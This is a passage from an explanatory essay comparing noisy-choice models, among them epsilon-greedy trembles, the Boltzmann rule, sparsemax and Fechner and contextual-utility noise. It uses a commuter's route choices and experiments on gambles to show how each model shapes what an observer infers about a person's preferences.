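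With ε at about 0.40, the commuter takes route A 73.1% of the time, as under the Boltzmann rule at β = 1, and each of the other two routes 13.4% of the time. For route C, which is ten points worse than A, that is some 4,000 times the Boltzmann probability. An observer who only counted evenings on A could not tell this commuter from the Boltzmann one, but this commuter takes C, the half-hour route, about once a week.

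### Other paths from random to optimal

Both rules have a single parameter that runs from random choice to perfect choice, but they take different paths between the two. The mixture takes a straight line, because each probability is a weighted average of its value under perfect choice and its value under random choice. The Boltzmann rule takes a geometric path, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescales them to add up to one. For example, giving a weight of 0.2 to a commuter with β = 5 and 0.8 to one who chooses at random produces a commuter with β = 1. (This only works if the better commuter is slightly fallible, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.)

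"Partly rational" can also mean that a person never makes bad choices but doesn't distinguish among the good ones. One such rule picks at random from the best fraction q of the options. If the three routes are laid end to end from best to worst, each taking up a third of a line, the commuter picks a random point in the first fraction q of the line. When q is 0.456, the commuter takes A 73.1% of the time, B 26.9% and C never. AI safety researchers call a machine that chooses in roughly this way a quantilizer, and have proposed it as a design for cautious AI systems rather than as a model of people.

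A similar rule picks at random from all the options within some tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of one point, the commuter takes A and B equally often and never takes C. The two rules can lead to different choices when the values change. If route C improved from 0 to 8.9 points, a commuter with a tolerance of 1.1 would start using it, but one who picks from the best two-thirds of the options would not, because C would still rank last.

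Sparsemax also excludes poor options, but it uses the size of the gaps among the good ones. It multiplies every value by a constant k, subtracts the same number τ from each result and replaces anything negative with zero:

$$P(i) = \max(0,\; k\,v_i - \tau)$$

The number τ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. With k = 0.462, τ is 3.89, and the commuter takes A 73.1% of the time, takes B 26.9% of the time and never takes C.

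Someone who maximises average value plus an entropy bonus, −Σ p log p, follows the Boltzmann rule. Replacing the entropy with 1 − Σ p² gives sparsemax. The Boltzmann rule gives every option some probability because the slope of the entropy bonus grows without limit as an option's probability approaches zero, whereas the slope of 1 − Σ p² is zero at that point, so sparsemax gives a poor enough option no probability.

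| Rule | Parameter | Route A (10) | Route B (9) | Route C (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ε = 0.40 | 73.1% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Boltzmann | β = 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.003% |
| Best fraction | q = 0.456 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Tolerance | 1 point | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Sparsemax | k = 0.462 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |

Three of these rules give almost identical probabilities for this set of routes, but their predictions would differ for another. If route B were worth 8 instead of 9, the commuter would still take it 26.9% of the time under the best-fraction rule, but only 11.9% under the Boltzmann rule and 3.8% under sparsemax. At a gap of 2.2 points, sparsemax would give B a probability of zero.

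As an option approaches this cutoff, the odds against it grow without limit. Pitis concludes that sparsemax is qualitatively different from Boltzmann. Sparsemax also violates IIA. If a new route worth 9.5 opens, τ rises, and A and B lose the same amount of probability, which is a much larger share of B's. The odds of A against B rise from 2.7 to 5.5, although neither has changed.

With the last three rules in the table, as with the perfect chooser, one evening on route C permanently rules out the true reward. Anyone who wants to use these rules on real demonstrations has to add some chance of a random choice, as the tremble does.

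### How much one choice can prove

The main attraction of the mixture model is that no single choice counts for very much. An observer compares two candidate rewards by how probable each makes the observed choice. Under the mixture this probability is never higher than 1 − ε + ε/n and never lower than ε/n, so one choice can change the odds between two rewards by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/n}{\varepsilon/n} = 1 + \frac{n(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

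For three routes and ε = 0.40, the limit is about 5.4. Suppose the true reward is (10, 9, 0) and an alternative swaps the best and worst routes, giving (0, 9, 10). Choosing route C on one evening multiplies the odds in favour of the swapped reward by 5.4 under the mixture, and by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, under the Boltzmann rule at β = 1. The Boltzmann factor has no upper limit unless the analyst restricts the range of the rewards.

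This changes what an observer infers about the commuter who takes A four times, B once and then misses a turn and ends up on C. An observer who uses the Boltzmann rule is 99.8% sure after the sixth evening that the commuter doesn't care about time. With the same three candidate rewards, an observer who uses the mixture is 90% confident after five evenings that the commuter wants to save time, and still 79% confident after the sixth.

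The protection depends on ε and on the number of options. One choice can change the odds by a factor of 298 with three routes and ε = 0.01, but by a factor of 31 with twenty routes and ε = 0.40. An analyst who sets ε very low because the person seems competent therefore gives up most of the protection.

The mixture has two smaller advantages. First, doubling every reward doesn't change the choice probabilities, so the analyst can interpret ε without knowing the scale of the rewards, which isn't true of β. The meaning of ε does still depend on the number of options. Second, the rule takes little computation, because the analyst has to find the best option and count the rest but doesn't need to add up an exponential for each one.

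### What the mixture throws away

The drawback of this robustness is that the mixture doesn't account for how bad each mistake is. It gives the commuter's choices the same probability whether the routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0, so observing choices among these three routes can't distinguish the two sets of rewards, however many evenings are observed. Nor can it show which of the two inferior routes is worse, as it could under the crude 70/25/5 rule, which uses the full ranking.

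An observer can recover some of this information if the options vary. If A closes for a month, the commuter's usual choice shows that B is better than C. If the city charges a toll on A and gradually raises it, the commuter will switch to B once the toll costs more than one point, which reveals the gap between A and B. An observer using the mixture can therefore measure gaps by finding where choices flip, but this requires situations on both sides of the flip, which demonstrations often don't include.

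The assumption that people make all mistakes equally often also looks false for driving. In Zhu and Levinson's GPS data, most detours added less than five minutes. A driver who trembled by picking uniformly from all possible routes across a city would usually lose far more time.

The mixture does especially badly when two options are nearly equal. Suppose the commuter takes A on 55 evenings out of 100 and B on the other 45. Most people would conclude that the routes are about equally good, and the Boltzmann rule at β = 1 gives a similar result, a gap of 0.2 points. But under the mixture with ε = 0.40, each evening on A multiplies the odds that A is better than B by 5.4, and each evening on B divides them by the same amount. The ten extra evenings on A make the odds more than 20 million to one. An observer who also considers an exact tie would favor it, but many methods search over rewards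 in which exact ties hardly ever occur. An observer using the mixture therefore underreacts to huge mistakes and overreacts to small ones, at least compared with one using the Boltzmann rule.

The same abruptness makes it hard to search for the best-fitting reward. If the value of route B rises while A stays at 10, B's probability stays at 13.4% until its value reaches 10. It is 43% at exactly 10 and 73% just above. Under the Boltzmann rule at β = 1, raising B from 9.9 to 10.1 only changes its probability from 47.5% to 52.5%. Programs that fit a reward usually make small adjustments and keep those that improve the likelihood. Under the mixture, almost no small adjustment changes the likelihood, so the analyst has to compare separate candidates or use another method that doesn't rely on slopes.

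Pitis lists ε-greedy as violating both IIA and strict monotonicity, the condition that a better option is always more probable than a worse one. It violates strict monotonicity because B and C have the same probability in the table. It violates IIA because closing route C lowers the odds of A against B from 5.4 to 4.0, as the random picks are now split between two routes instead of three. Adding a good option changes the odds more. If a new route worth 10.1 opens, six seconds faster than A, then A is no longer the best and its probability falls from 73% to 10%, the same as C's.

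### The same average reward with more or less entropy

Matching the two rules by how often the commuter takes route A makes the mixture look better than it is. At the settings in the table, the mixture loses an average of 1.5 points per drive, while the Boltzmann rule loses only 0.27. Comparing choosers with the same average loss is arguably fairer.

*Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization* (Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison mathematically. It considers someone who doesn't fully trust their own estimates of the options and will give up a fixed amount of expected reward to explore. Of all the sets of probabilities that give up exactly that amount, the Boltzmann rule has the most entropy. The paper looks for the set with the least entropy, on the condition that a better option is never less probable than a worse one.

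The rule with the lowest entropy is often the mixture. Suppose the commuter loses an average of 0.2 points per drive, as in the earlier record of four evenings on A and one on B. The Boltzmann commuter then takes A 80% of the time and B nearly all the rest. The entropy-minimising commuter takes A 96.4% of the time and B and C 1.8% each, which is a mixture with ε of about 0.055. Its entropy is 0.18, compared with 0.50 for the Boltzmann rule. The Boltzmann commuter often makes a small mistake, while the entropy-minimising commuter rarely errs but is as likely to make a terrible choice as a slightly bad one. To tell them apart, an observer has to look at the size of each mistake.

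The concavity of entropy also explains why its minimum is less well behaved than its maximum. Because the graph of entropy bulges upwards like a dome, only one rule maximises it, and that rule changes smoothly as the rewards change. The local minima lie at the corners of the permitted region, and there are several of them. Allahverdyan and colleagues prove that the mixture is always one of these local minima, but it isn't always the lowest. When the two inferior options are about equally bad and losses are small, the lowest minimum is the rule of choosing only between the best and second-best options.

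With intermediate values, the lowest corner can change suddenly. Suppose the routes are worth 10, 6.7 and 0. As the average loss passes about 1.5 points, the entropy-minimising commuter switches from taking the routes 77%, 11% and 11% of the time to 55%, 45% and 0%. So someone willing to lose slightly more abandons the worst route completely. Allahverdyan and colleagues compare this to cognitive dissonance, in which people who have invested more in something become more single-minded about it. They don't test the comparison on anyone's choices, so it is suggestive at best.

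Allahverdyan and colleagues also describe the entropy minimiser as averse to risk, because for a given average loss it puts more probability on the best option. Most people would call the Boltzmann commuter more cautious, because in the example with a loss of 0.2 points, the entropy minimiser's occasional drive on route C makes the variance of its results about eleven times as large. The researchers acknowledge that avoiding the worst option and favouring the best are different ways to limit risk, and that the two can conflict.

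### Boltzmann choice with a tremble

Real people probably make both kinds of mistake. They confuse options that are nearly equal, and once in a while they do something that has nothing to do with the options, like missing an exit during a phone call. A rule with two parameters can represent both:

$$P(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\exp(\beta v_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta v_j)} + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

With β = 1 and ε = 0.05, the commuter takes A 71% of the time, B 27% and C 1.7%. The figures for A and B are almost the same as under the plain Boltzmann rule, but the commuter takes C once in 60 evenings instead of once in 30,000.

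This mixture has some of the benefits of both rules. One choice among three routes can change the odds between two rewards by a factor of at most 58. After the six evenings that end on route C, the observer is 45% confident that the commuter wants to save time, and one more evening on A raises this to 64%. Under the plain Boltzmann rule, the observer would need about eight more evenings on A to return to even odds between wanting to save time and not caring.

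The rule also keeps some of the evidence that small mistakes give about how close the options are in value. Four evenings on A and one on B are 4.8 times as likely if the routes are worth (10, 9, 0) as if they are worth (10, 1, 0). This ratio is about 620 under the plain Boltzmann rule and 1 under the mixture. The drop from 620 to 4.8 is reasonable because, if the commuter sometimes picks routes at random, one evening on B is only weak evidence that B is nearly as good as A. Several such evenings would be strong evidence.

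It can be hard to estimate the two parameters separately. If a commuter only ever chooses between A and B and picks B 27% of the time, the data fit both β = 1 with no trembles and an otherwise perfect chooser who trembles 54% of the time. Separating the two requires choices with different gaps in value. As the gap grows, Boltzmann errors disappear but trembles remain, so β determines how quickly the error rate falls and ε determines where it levels off. Choices between gambles are well suited to testing for this pattern because an experimenter can vary the gap at will. The tremble again breaks IIA, though only slightly when ε is small.

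*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* uses an extended version of this rule. Its subjects are three AI language models, not people. They played games in which each player repeatedly chooses a whole number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a shared project. In these games one's own payoff, the other player's payoff and the environment can pull in different directions. The probability of an action a is

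$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\big] + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

Here p_full is the Boltzmann probability for a player who considers all the remaining rounds, p_one is the Boltzmann probability for a player who considers only the current round, and ω is the probability of considering only the current round. Both Boltzmann probabilities include a bonus b for repeating the previous action, added to β times that action's value before exponentiating. With β = 1 and b = 1, a commuter who took route B last night would be equally likely to take A or B tonight, because the bonus would cancel A's one-point advantage.

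The study estimated these parameters together with the language models' preferences. It ran 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times to measure how much the choices vary when nothing else does, which helps separate imprecise choice from lapses. The full fitted rule predicted choices in held-back scenarios better than a rule that estimated the preferences but assumed full planning and almost no errors. It also did better than versions that fixed the preferences at those the language models had been told to have and estimated only how they made choices.

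These comparisons support fitting preferences and errors together, but they provide little evidence about the tremble itself. None of them removes only the random lapses, so the improvement could come from the Boltzmann noise, the limited planning or the repetition bonus. Even a clear result for language models would not show how often people tremble.

### Trembles in longer tasks

When a task involves many steps, the analyst has to decide what is random. The person might tremble separately at each step, or might demonstrate the task perfectly most of the time but pick a whole trajectory at random in a fraction ε of demonstrations.

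The difference is large for long tasks. Suppose a drive has twenty junctions with two turns at each, every wrong turn adds a few minutes, and the driver can always carry on from there. With ε = 0.1 at each junction, the driver turns the wrong way at any given junction 5% of the time and makes no mistakes on 36% of drives. If the driver instead chooses a whole trajectory at random with probability ε = 0.1, at least 90% of drives are perfect, and the rest are spread evenly over about a million possible trajectories. A drive whose only wrong turn is at the seventh junction is about 200,000 times as probable under the first model as under the second.

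When the driver makes one wrong turn in twenty, the separate-trembles model still counts the other nineteen turns as evidence about the reward. The random-trajectory model treats the whole drive as noise, because every imperfect trajectory has the same tiny probability whatever the person wants. The random-trajectory model might suit a bored participant who clicks through an experiment without reading it, but it is a poor model of a competent driver who misses one exit. But separate trembles weaken the limit on how much evidence a demonstration can provide. One turn can change the odds between two rewards by a factor of at most 19 here, so twenty turns can change them by a factor of up to 19²⁰.

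People may or may not take their own future trembles into account. Suppose route A is now worth only 8 points, and the commuter trembles with ε = 0.4 at each junction. The left turn still leads to A, and the right turn leads to the junction between B, worth 9, and C, worth 0. A commuter who expects to choose perfectly later values the right turn at 9 and prefers it to A. A commuter who foresees the trembles expects to end up at C one time in five after turning right. The right turn is then worth 7.2, so turning left is better.

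| | Route A (8) | Route B (9) | Route C (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not foresee trembles | 20% | 64% | 16% | 7.4 |
| Foresees trembles | 80% | 16% | 4% | 7.8 |

The two commuters want the same things and are equally careless, yet their usual routes differ. An observer who wrongly assumes that the second commuter ignores future trembles will conclude that this commuter prefers A to B. Foresight also affects Boltzmann choosers, but in the earlier comparison at β = 0.1 it shifted the probability of each route by only a few percentage points. Under the mixture, foresight can change which turn is best, which swaps the two turns' probabilities.

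The language-model study assumes that players don't foresee their errors. It calculates the value of each action as if the player would choose perfectly in later rounds. Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice*, make the opposite assumption. In their model the value of a situation is

$$V = (1-\varepsilon)\max_a Q(a) + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_a Q(a)$$

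which is what someone would expect to get who knows that a fraction ε of their future choices will be random. Neither study tests its assumption against the alternative.

### Trembles in an experiment on consumer choice

Khosravi and colleagues asked 305 people to choose among three fictitious airlines for ten flights on each of ten routes. After each flight, participants saw whether it was on time or delayed. An airline that did well on one route tended to do well on others, so earlier experience was useful but not decisive. The researchers mainly wanted to know how people apply such experience to a new route.

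They compared several planners that all followed the ε-greedy rule. One discarded everything it had learned at the start of each flight route. Another kept track of every hypothesis about how good each airline was in general, and weighed them all at every decision. A third started each route by picking one of these hypotheses at random, favoring more plausible ones, as its starting assumption. The third planner predicted people's choices best in all four versions of the experiment, including choices by people whose data they had not used to set ε.

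In this study, the planners' evaluation of each airline already includes the value of what they could learn by trying it. Trembles therefore represent only the choices that this evaluation leaves unexplained, not sensible exploration of less familiar airlines.

As a check, they replaced ε-greedy with the Boltzmann rule, and the third planner still did best. Under ε-greedy, the forgetful planner had fitted better than the one that weighed every hypothesis, but under the Boltzmann rule it fitted worse over a wide range of noise levels. This may be because ε-greedy penalises a planner just as much when a person picks an airline it rates almost equal to the best as when the person picks a terrible one, while the Boltzmann rule penalises the near miss less. The check shows that the choice of rule can affect conclusions about how people think, though it doesn't show which rule describes people's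 errors better.

Estimates of ε may also overstate how often people choose at random. Khosravi and colleagues tested a version of the forgetful planner whose trembles could become rarer with practice. Its best-fitting ε started between 0.50 and 0.63 on the first flight route, depending on the version of the experiment, and fell to between 0.28 and 0.42 by the last. Taken literally, people chose at random at least half the time at first, which is hard to believe when their payment depended on their choices. It is more likely that the model misrepresented what people remembered, and that the fitted ε was higher to account for the choices it failed to predict.

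Two other results support this reading. The third planner, with a constant ε, predicted each new person's hundred choices better than the improving forgetful planner, typically assigning them 11 to 36 times the probability. Among the planners that carried experience over, those that considered more hypotheses, and so came closer to ideal reasoning, tended to need a larger ε to fit the same people. A high tremble rate can therefore mean either that people are careless or that the analyst has misjudged what they were trying to do.

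## Noise in values and tastes, tested on gambles

One way to tell whether a person chose carelessly or an observer misjudged their aims is to ask the person the same question twice. If the answers differ and nothing relevant has changed in between, no fixed ranking of the options can explain both. Economists and psychologists have mostly run this test with gambles, which are easy to describe exactly, repeat and pay out.

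People often change their answers when they face the same choice between gambles twice. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, lists eight studies that repeated questions in this way. Depending on the study, the average participant switched on 12% to 33% of the repeated questions. In one of these experiments, which John Hey and Chris Orme published in 1994, 80 people answered 100 questions and then answered them again seven to ten days later. They switched on about a quarter of the questions. Some people never switched, while others switched half the time, as they would if they had tossed a coin. The delay is not the main reason, because people also switch often when only minutes separate the two questions, as Wilcox (2008) points out in *Stochastically more risk averse*.

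If a person independently picks one of two options with probability p on each occasion, they switch between occasions with probability 2p(1 − p). A switching rate of 25% therefore means they give their less common answer about 15% of the time.

In a 1951 experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble that paid a prize about a third of the time and otherwise cost them 5 cents. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. Between those amounts, the participant gradually accepted more often as the prize grew. So the noise depended on how good the offer was, at least for this person.

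### Noisy values, changing tastes and trembles

Suppose someone can have £10 for certain or a 50% chance of £25. In expected utility theory, a gamble's value is its average utility, where utility is the reward the person gets from an amount of money. If utility is the square root of the amount, the certain £10 is worth 3.16 and the gamble is worth 2.5, so the person should take the £10 every time. Suppose they take it only nine times out of ten.

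A Fechner model, named after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, explains the tenth choice by noise in comparing the two values. The person prefers S to R if V(S) − V(R) plus a random disturbance is above zero, so

$$P(\text{choose } S) = F\big(\lambda\,[V(S)-V(R)]\big)$$

Here F is an S-shaped curve that depends on the noise distribution, and λ measures precision. Normal noise gives the probit model, and logistic noise gives the logit model, which for two options is the Boltzmann rule with β = λ. The person in the example has λ = 1.94 under probit or 3.32 under logit.

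In a random preference model, a person's utility function varies randomly from one choice to the next, and the person always picks the best option under the current one. Wilcox describes this as drawing a utility function from an urn and putting it back afterwards. For example, utility could be the amount of money raised to a random power, with every value between 0 and 0.84 equally likely. Low powers make the person cautious, because extra money then adds little utility. The person prefers the gamble only when the power is above 0.756, which happens 10% of the time.

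The third account is the tremble. With ε = 0.2, the person picks at random 20% of the time, so they choose the less preferred gamble 10% of the time. Economists often call this the constant error model and report the error rate, here 10%, instead of ε.

All three accounts fit the nine-to-one split perfectly, but they imply different things about what the person wants. Under Fechner noise and trembles, the person has one set of tastes and sometimes acts against them. Under random preference, the person never makes a mistake, and the observer has to infer a distribution of tastes. Someone who wants to help this person has to decide which of those tastes to serve.

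### A gamble that is better in every respect

If we replace the certain £10 with a 50% chance of £24, nobody who likes money should choose that over a 50% chance of £25. Economists say that one gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. Dominance separates the three accounts because it does not depend on how cautious the person is.

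The table keeps the settings from the example, using probit for the Fechner model.

| Choice | Fechner noise | Random preference | Tremble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a 50% chance of £25 over a certain £10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Takes a 50% chance of £24 over a 50% chance of £25 | 46% | 0% | 10% |
| Takes a 50% chance of £9 over a certain £10 | 0.06% | 0% | 10% |

Fechner noise produces frequent errors in the second row because the two gambles have almost the same value. The model cannot represent that the comparison is easy because the chances are identical and £25 is more than £24. In the third row the values are far apart and the errors almost disappear. The logit model gives an error rate of 0.4% there because its noise has fatter tails. Trembles occur equally often in every row.

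*Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) tested these predictions in an experiment that asked people each question twice. People chose dominated gambles less often than the Fechner model predicts, but they sometimes did choose them, which random preference cannot explain. The constant error model generally did poorly. Some other patterns contradicted expected utility combined with any of the three models.

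Another hard case is a coin toss between two gambles. Suppose the person can also let a coin decide between the certain £10 and the 50% chance of £25. Under expected utility, this third option is worth 2.83, halfway between the other two. Whatever the person's tastes, it can never be better than both, so someone with random preferences never picks it (except in a tie). The Boltzmann rule with β = 3.32 gives it a probability of 23%. Picking the coin toss can therefore look like a violation of expected utility under random preferences, but like ordinary noise under the Boltzmann rule. Wilcox traces this kind of contrast back to work by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak in 1963.

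An observer can repair either model by adding a tremble, a small chance that the person chooses at random. *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared combinations of noise models and utility theories using two samples of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices between pairs of gambles. Random preference with a tremble fit best when combined with rank-dependent utility, which replaces the stated probabilities with distorted ones, so a person might treat a 5% chance of the top prize as if it were 10%.

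Trembles became rarer as people gained experience, and their choices moved closer to expected utility. Stott reports that, in a version of the analysis that combined probit noise with trembles, trembles changed answers at a rate of 11.1% at the start of the experiment and 1.4% at the end. These figures are more believable than the tremble rates of over 50% in the airline experiment, because here the model could also explain close calls by probit noise.

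Wilcox fixes Fechner noise differently. When one gamble dominates the other, the model assumes that the person sees this and errs only by trembling. One version, fitted to Hey and Orme's data, has a tremble rate of about 4.5%, which implies that people would choose a dominated gamble about 2% of the time. That rate is sensible, but the analyst has to decide in advance which comparisons people find obvious.

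### Noise that depends on the situation

Fechner models have a less visible problem with risk aversion. A certain £100 and an even chance of £50 or £150 both pay £100 on average, so a more risk-averse person should take the certain £100 more often. Economists often measure risk aversion with ρ, where the utility of £x is x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or log x when ρ = 1. The middle column below shows how often a person takes the certain £100 under a probit model with λ = 1.

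| Risk aversion ρ | Fechner noise | Contextual utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% |
| 1 | 56% | 74% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 89% |

Under Fechner noise, very risk-averse people choose almost at random, because raising ρ also flattens the utility function around £100, which shrinks the difference in value while the noise stays the same size. As with β, precision can be interpreted only once the scale of the rewards is fixed, and here the scale changes with ρ, the taste the analyst wants to measure. Wilcox tries five ways to rescale utility and finds a pair of gambles for which none of them works. A rescaling can fix the problem for one set of amounts, but the problem returns for sets of larger amounts.

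Wilcox's solution, contextual utility, makes the noise proportional to the range of utilities at stake:

$$P(\text{choose } S) = F\left(\lambda\,\frac{V(S)-V(R)}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)$$

Here u_max and u_min are the utilities of the best and worst outcomes in the pair. The right-hand column of the table uses λ = 5, and the certain £100 now becomes more popular as risk aversion rises. Wilcox proves that the same is true of the safer gamble in any pair where both gambles use the same three amounts and have the same average payout, but one has more spread-out payouts. The proof assumes that people weigh probabilities in the same way and are equally precise.

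The idea has some psychological support. In hearing experiments from the 1950s, people confused the same tones more often when the whole set of tones covered a wider range. Oddly, contextual utility with the utility function above also implies that multiplying every payout in an experiment by ten wouldn't make people choose more carefully, because the difference in value and the range would grow by the same factor. Narrowing the range of outcomes would do more to reduce the noise in their choices.

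The formula doesn't carry over directly to choices without risk. If the commuter chooses between two routes with known travel times, the difference between their values equals the full range, so the fraction is always one. The error rate would then be the same whether the slower route took one extra minute or thirty. Wilcox avoids this by applying the formula only when neither option dominates the other.

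Osher Lerner's *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the single β with a function β(s), which can take a different value in each state (each situation the person can be in). A driver could have a high β at a familiar junction and a low one at a confusing roundabout. This way of varying noise is better suited to demonstrations. Lerner has reported only preliminary results.

If each junction has its own β, an observer may be unable to tell which turns matter more to the driver, because choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. To tell them apart, the observer would need a further assumption, such as that similar junctions have similar values of β.

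### How the theory of value changes the winner

Two prominent studies of gambles in 1994 used different error models. David Harless and Colin Camerer assumed a constant error rate and fitted everyone's choices together, while John Hey and Chris Orme assumed Fechner noise and fitted each person separately. Both pairs of researchers wanted to find the best theory of how people value gambles, and they modeled errors only to help them do so.

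Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, asked whether this detail mattered. They fitted nine theories of value to the choices of each of Hey and Orme's 80 participants, once with each error model. They compared the fits by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed choices. The table shows how many people each error model fitted better in the first session, under five of the nine theories.

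| Theory of value | Fechner noise fits better | Constant error fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payout | 28 | 52 |
| Expected utility | 49 | 31 |
| Regret theory | 60 | 20 |
| Rank-dependent, power curve | 37 | 43 |
| Rank-dependent, Quiggin's curve | 24 | 56 |

The last two theories differ only in the curve that distorts the probabilities. An analyst who assumed expected utility would conclude that people make Fechner errors, while one who assumed the version with Quiggin's curve would conclude that they tremble. The second session gave similar results for both theories.

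Carbone and Hey compared all eighteen combinations by their log-likelihood, minus one for each fitted parameter. Quiggin's curve with constant errors ranked first for 27 of the 80 people, more than any other combination.

But people also differed in which error model fitted them best. When Carbone and Hey combined the two sessions, 32 people's choices significantly favoured Fechner noise across the nine theories, and 21 people's significantly favoured constant errors. Chance alone would have produced about four significant results in total. A single error model would therefore misdescribe many of these people.

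Carbone and Hey suggest that errors depend on how someone works out an answer. A person who maximises expected utility evaluates each gamble in one step. A person who follows rank-dependent utility has to rank the outcomes, assign utilities, distort the probabilities and combine the results, and can make a mistake at any of these steps. This is plausible, but another explanation is that the constant error model, like the mixture, takes no account of how large each mistake is. A theory that predicts the direction of most choices but gets the size of the differences wrong will therefore look better with constant errors, however the person evaluates the gambles.

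With constant errors, as with the mixture model, the computer can easily miss the best fit, and Carbone and Hey acknowledge that they might have missed it. A miss would make constant errors look worse than they are, so it cannot explain why constant errors did well with Quiggin's curve. It might explain part of why they did badly with regret theory, which has more parameters to search over.

### The choice of questions

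Stott ran a larger comparison, in which all the models were versions of cumulative prospect theory. When all the outcomes are gains, as they were here, this theory is a form of rank-dependent utility. Stott combined eight utility functions, eight ways to distort probabilities and four choice rules into 256 models, and fitted every model to each of 96 people, who had made 90 choices apiece. The choice rules were logit, probit, constant error and a ratio rule based on Luce's work, in which the odds of choosing one gamble over another are the ratio of their values raised to some power.

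The best model used logit. Replacing logit with probit alone made the fit slightly but significantly worse. Across all the combinations, though, the ratio rule had the best mean rank, 107 out of 256, followed by logit at 117, probit at 120 and constant error at 169. When Stott removed the functions that performed poorly, the remaining three choice rules no longer differed significantly on average. These results are good evidence against constant error but only weak evidence for logit.

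Constant errors did well in Carbone and Hey's study and came last in Stott's. Stott suggests that Hey and Orme's questions may have been too similar in difficulty. Compare these two questions:

- a 40% chance of £40, or a 50% chance of £30
- a 5% chance of £40, or a 95% chance of £30

Almost everybody should find the second question easier and switch answers less often. If an experiment contains only hard questions or only easy ones, the error rate will look constant even if it isn't. One of the repeated-choice studies on Stott's list provides independent evidence that the rate varies, with switching ranging from 0% on some questions to 40% on others.

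Stott's questions included no dominated gambles, which are the hardest case for Fechner noise, and Stott did not test random preference. The gambles had stated prizes of up to £40,000, but Stott scaled the payments down so that nobody could win more than £5. People may have answered less carefully than they would have with £40,000 at stake.

### Predicting new amounts and new people

In Hey and Orme's data, the gambles paid £0, £10, £20 or £30. To test how well the models predict choices over a new combination of these amounts, Wilcox fitted them to choices among gambles over £0, £10 and £20 and over £0, £10 and £30, then used them to predict choices among gambles over £10, £20 and £30. The test was demanding because people chose the safer gamble 76% of the time in the first two sets but only 38% of the time in the third, even though the probabilities were the same.

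The table converts Wilcox's log-likelihoods into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made. Tossing a coin would score 50%. The "fitted" columns come from models trained on all three sets.

| Error model | Expected utility, fitted | Expected utility, new amounts | Rank-dependent, fitted | Rank-dependent, new amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fechner (logit) | 64.2% | 54.8% | 64.8% | 55.0% |
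| Ratio rule | 63.5% | 55.3% | 64.3% | 54.2% |
| Random preference | 64.0% | 55.5% | 64.7% | 55.8% |
| Contextual utility | 64.3% | 56.2% | 64.9% | 56.5% |

On the choices used for fitting, contextual utility does slightly better than Fechner noise, but the difference is not statistically significant. On new amounts, it does significantly better than every rival. The error model matters more than the theory of value in this test. Replacing Fechner noise with contextual utility improves predictions for new amounts by about 1.5 points, while replacing expected utility with rank-dependent utility improves them by at most 0.3. Still, even the best model predicts choices with new amounts only slightly better than chance, so contextual utility is not a reliable way to predict an individual's choices in an unfamiliar situation.

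The ratio rule does badly here, although it had the best average rank in Stott's study. One possible reason is that ratios depend on where the value scale has its zero. Every question in Stott's experiment included an outcome of £0, which gives a natural zero, whereas Wilcox tested the models' predictions on choices among gambles that always paid something.

Random preference also does worse in Wilcox's study than in the 2002 study by Loomes and colleagues. The 2002 study reused Loomes and Sugden's data, in which dominated gambles put Fechner noise at a disadvantage. Each participant also faced gambles built from a single set of amounts, and Wilcox notes that contextual utility and Fechner noise are indistinguishable in that case. So the two studies do not really contradict each other. Random preference is also awkward to use, and Wilcox had to leave out a quarter of Hey and Orme's questions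 because he had no straightforward way to extend the rank-dependent version to a fourth set of amounts.

In *Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk*, Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) tested predictions for new people instead of new amounts. They asked 100 students at a Greek university to make 20 choices each, for example between a safer gamble that paid €2 or €1.60 and a riskier one that paid €3.85 or €0.10. Half the choices used these amounts and half used amounts five times as large. The researchers fitted each model to the choices of all but one student, predicted that student's choices, and repeated this for every student.

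They compared normal noise with what they call the Luce model, although their formula for it is the Boltzmann rule, not the ratio rule that Stott tested. Neither type of noise was consistently better. Contextual utility improved every model. The best model assumed that some choices follow expected utility and others rank-dependent utility, with normal noise and the contextual correction. It assigned an average probability of 65.7% to a new person's choices, compared with 63.6% for expected utility with plain Fechner noise.

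This is weaker support for contextual utility than it looks. The gambles used only two sets of amounts, one a multiple of the other, so the range of outcomes hardly varied in the way that Wilcox's test requires. The researchers also modelled all participants as having the same tastes, so differences between people had to show up as noise. Finally, they dropped 16 students who chose a certain €2 over a certain €3.85 in a comprehension check. That was a reasonable precaution, but removing people who had chosen a dominated option also removed much of the evidence about trembles.

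How much the students seem to value money depends on how noise enters the model. When the rank-dependent model is fitted with plain Fechner noise, they appear clearly risk-averse about money (ρ = 0.65) and almost accurate in how they treat probabilities. With the contextual correction, the same choices make them appear risk-neutral about money (ρ close to zero) but inclined to ignore any chance below about 20%.

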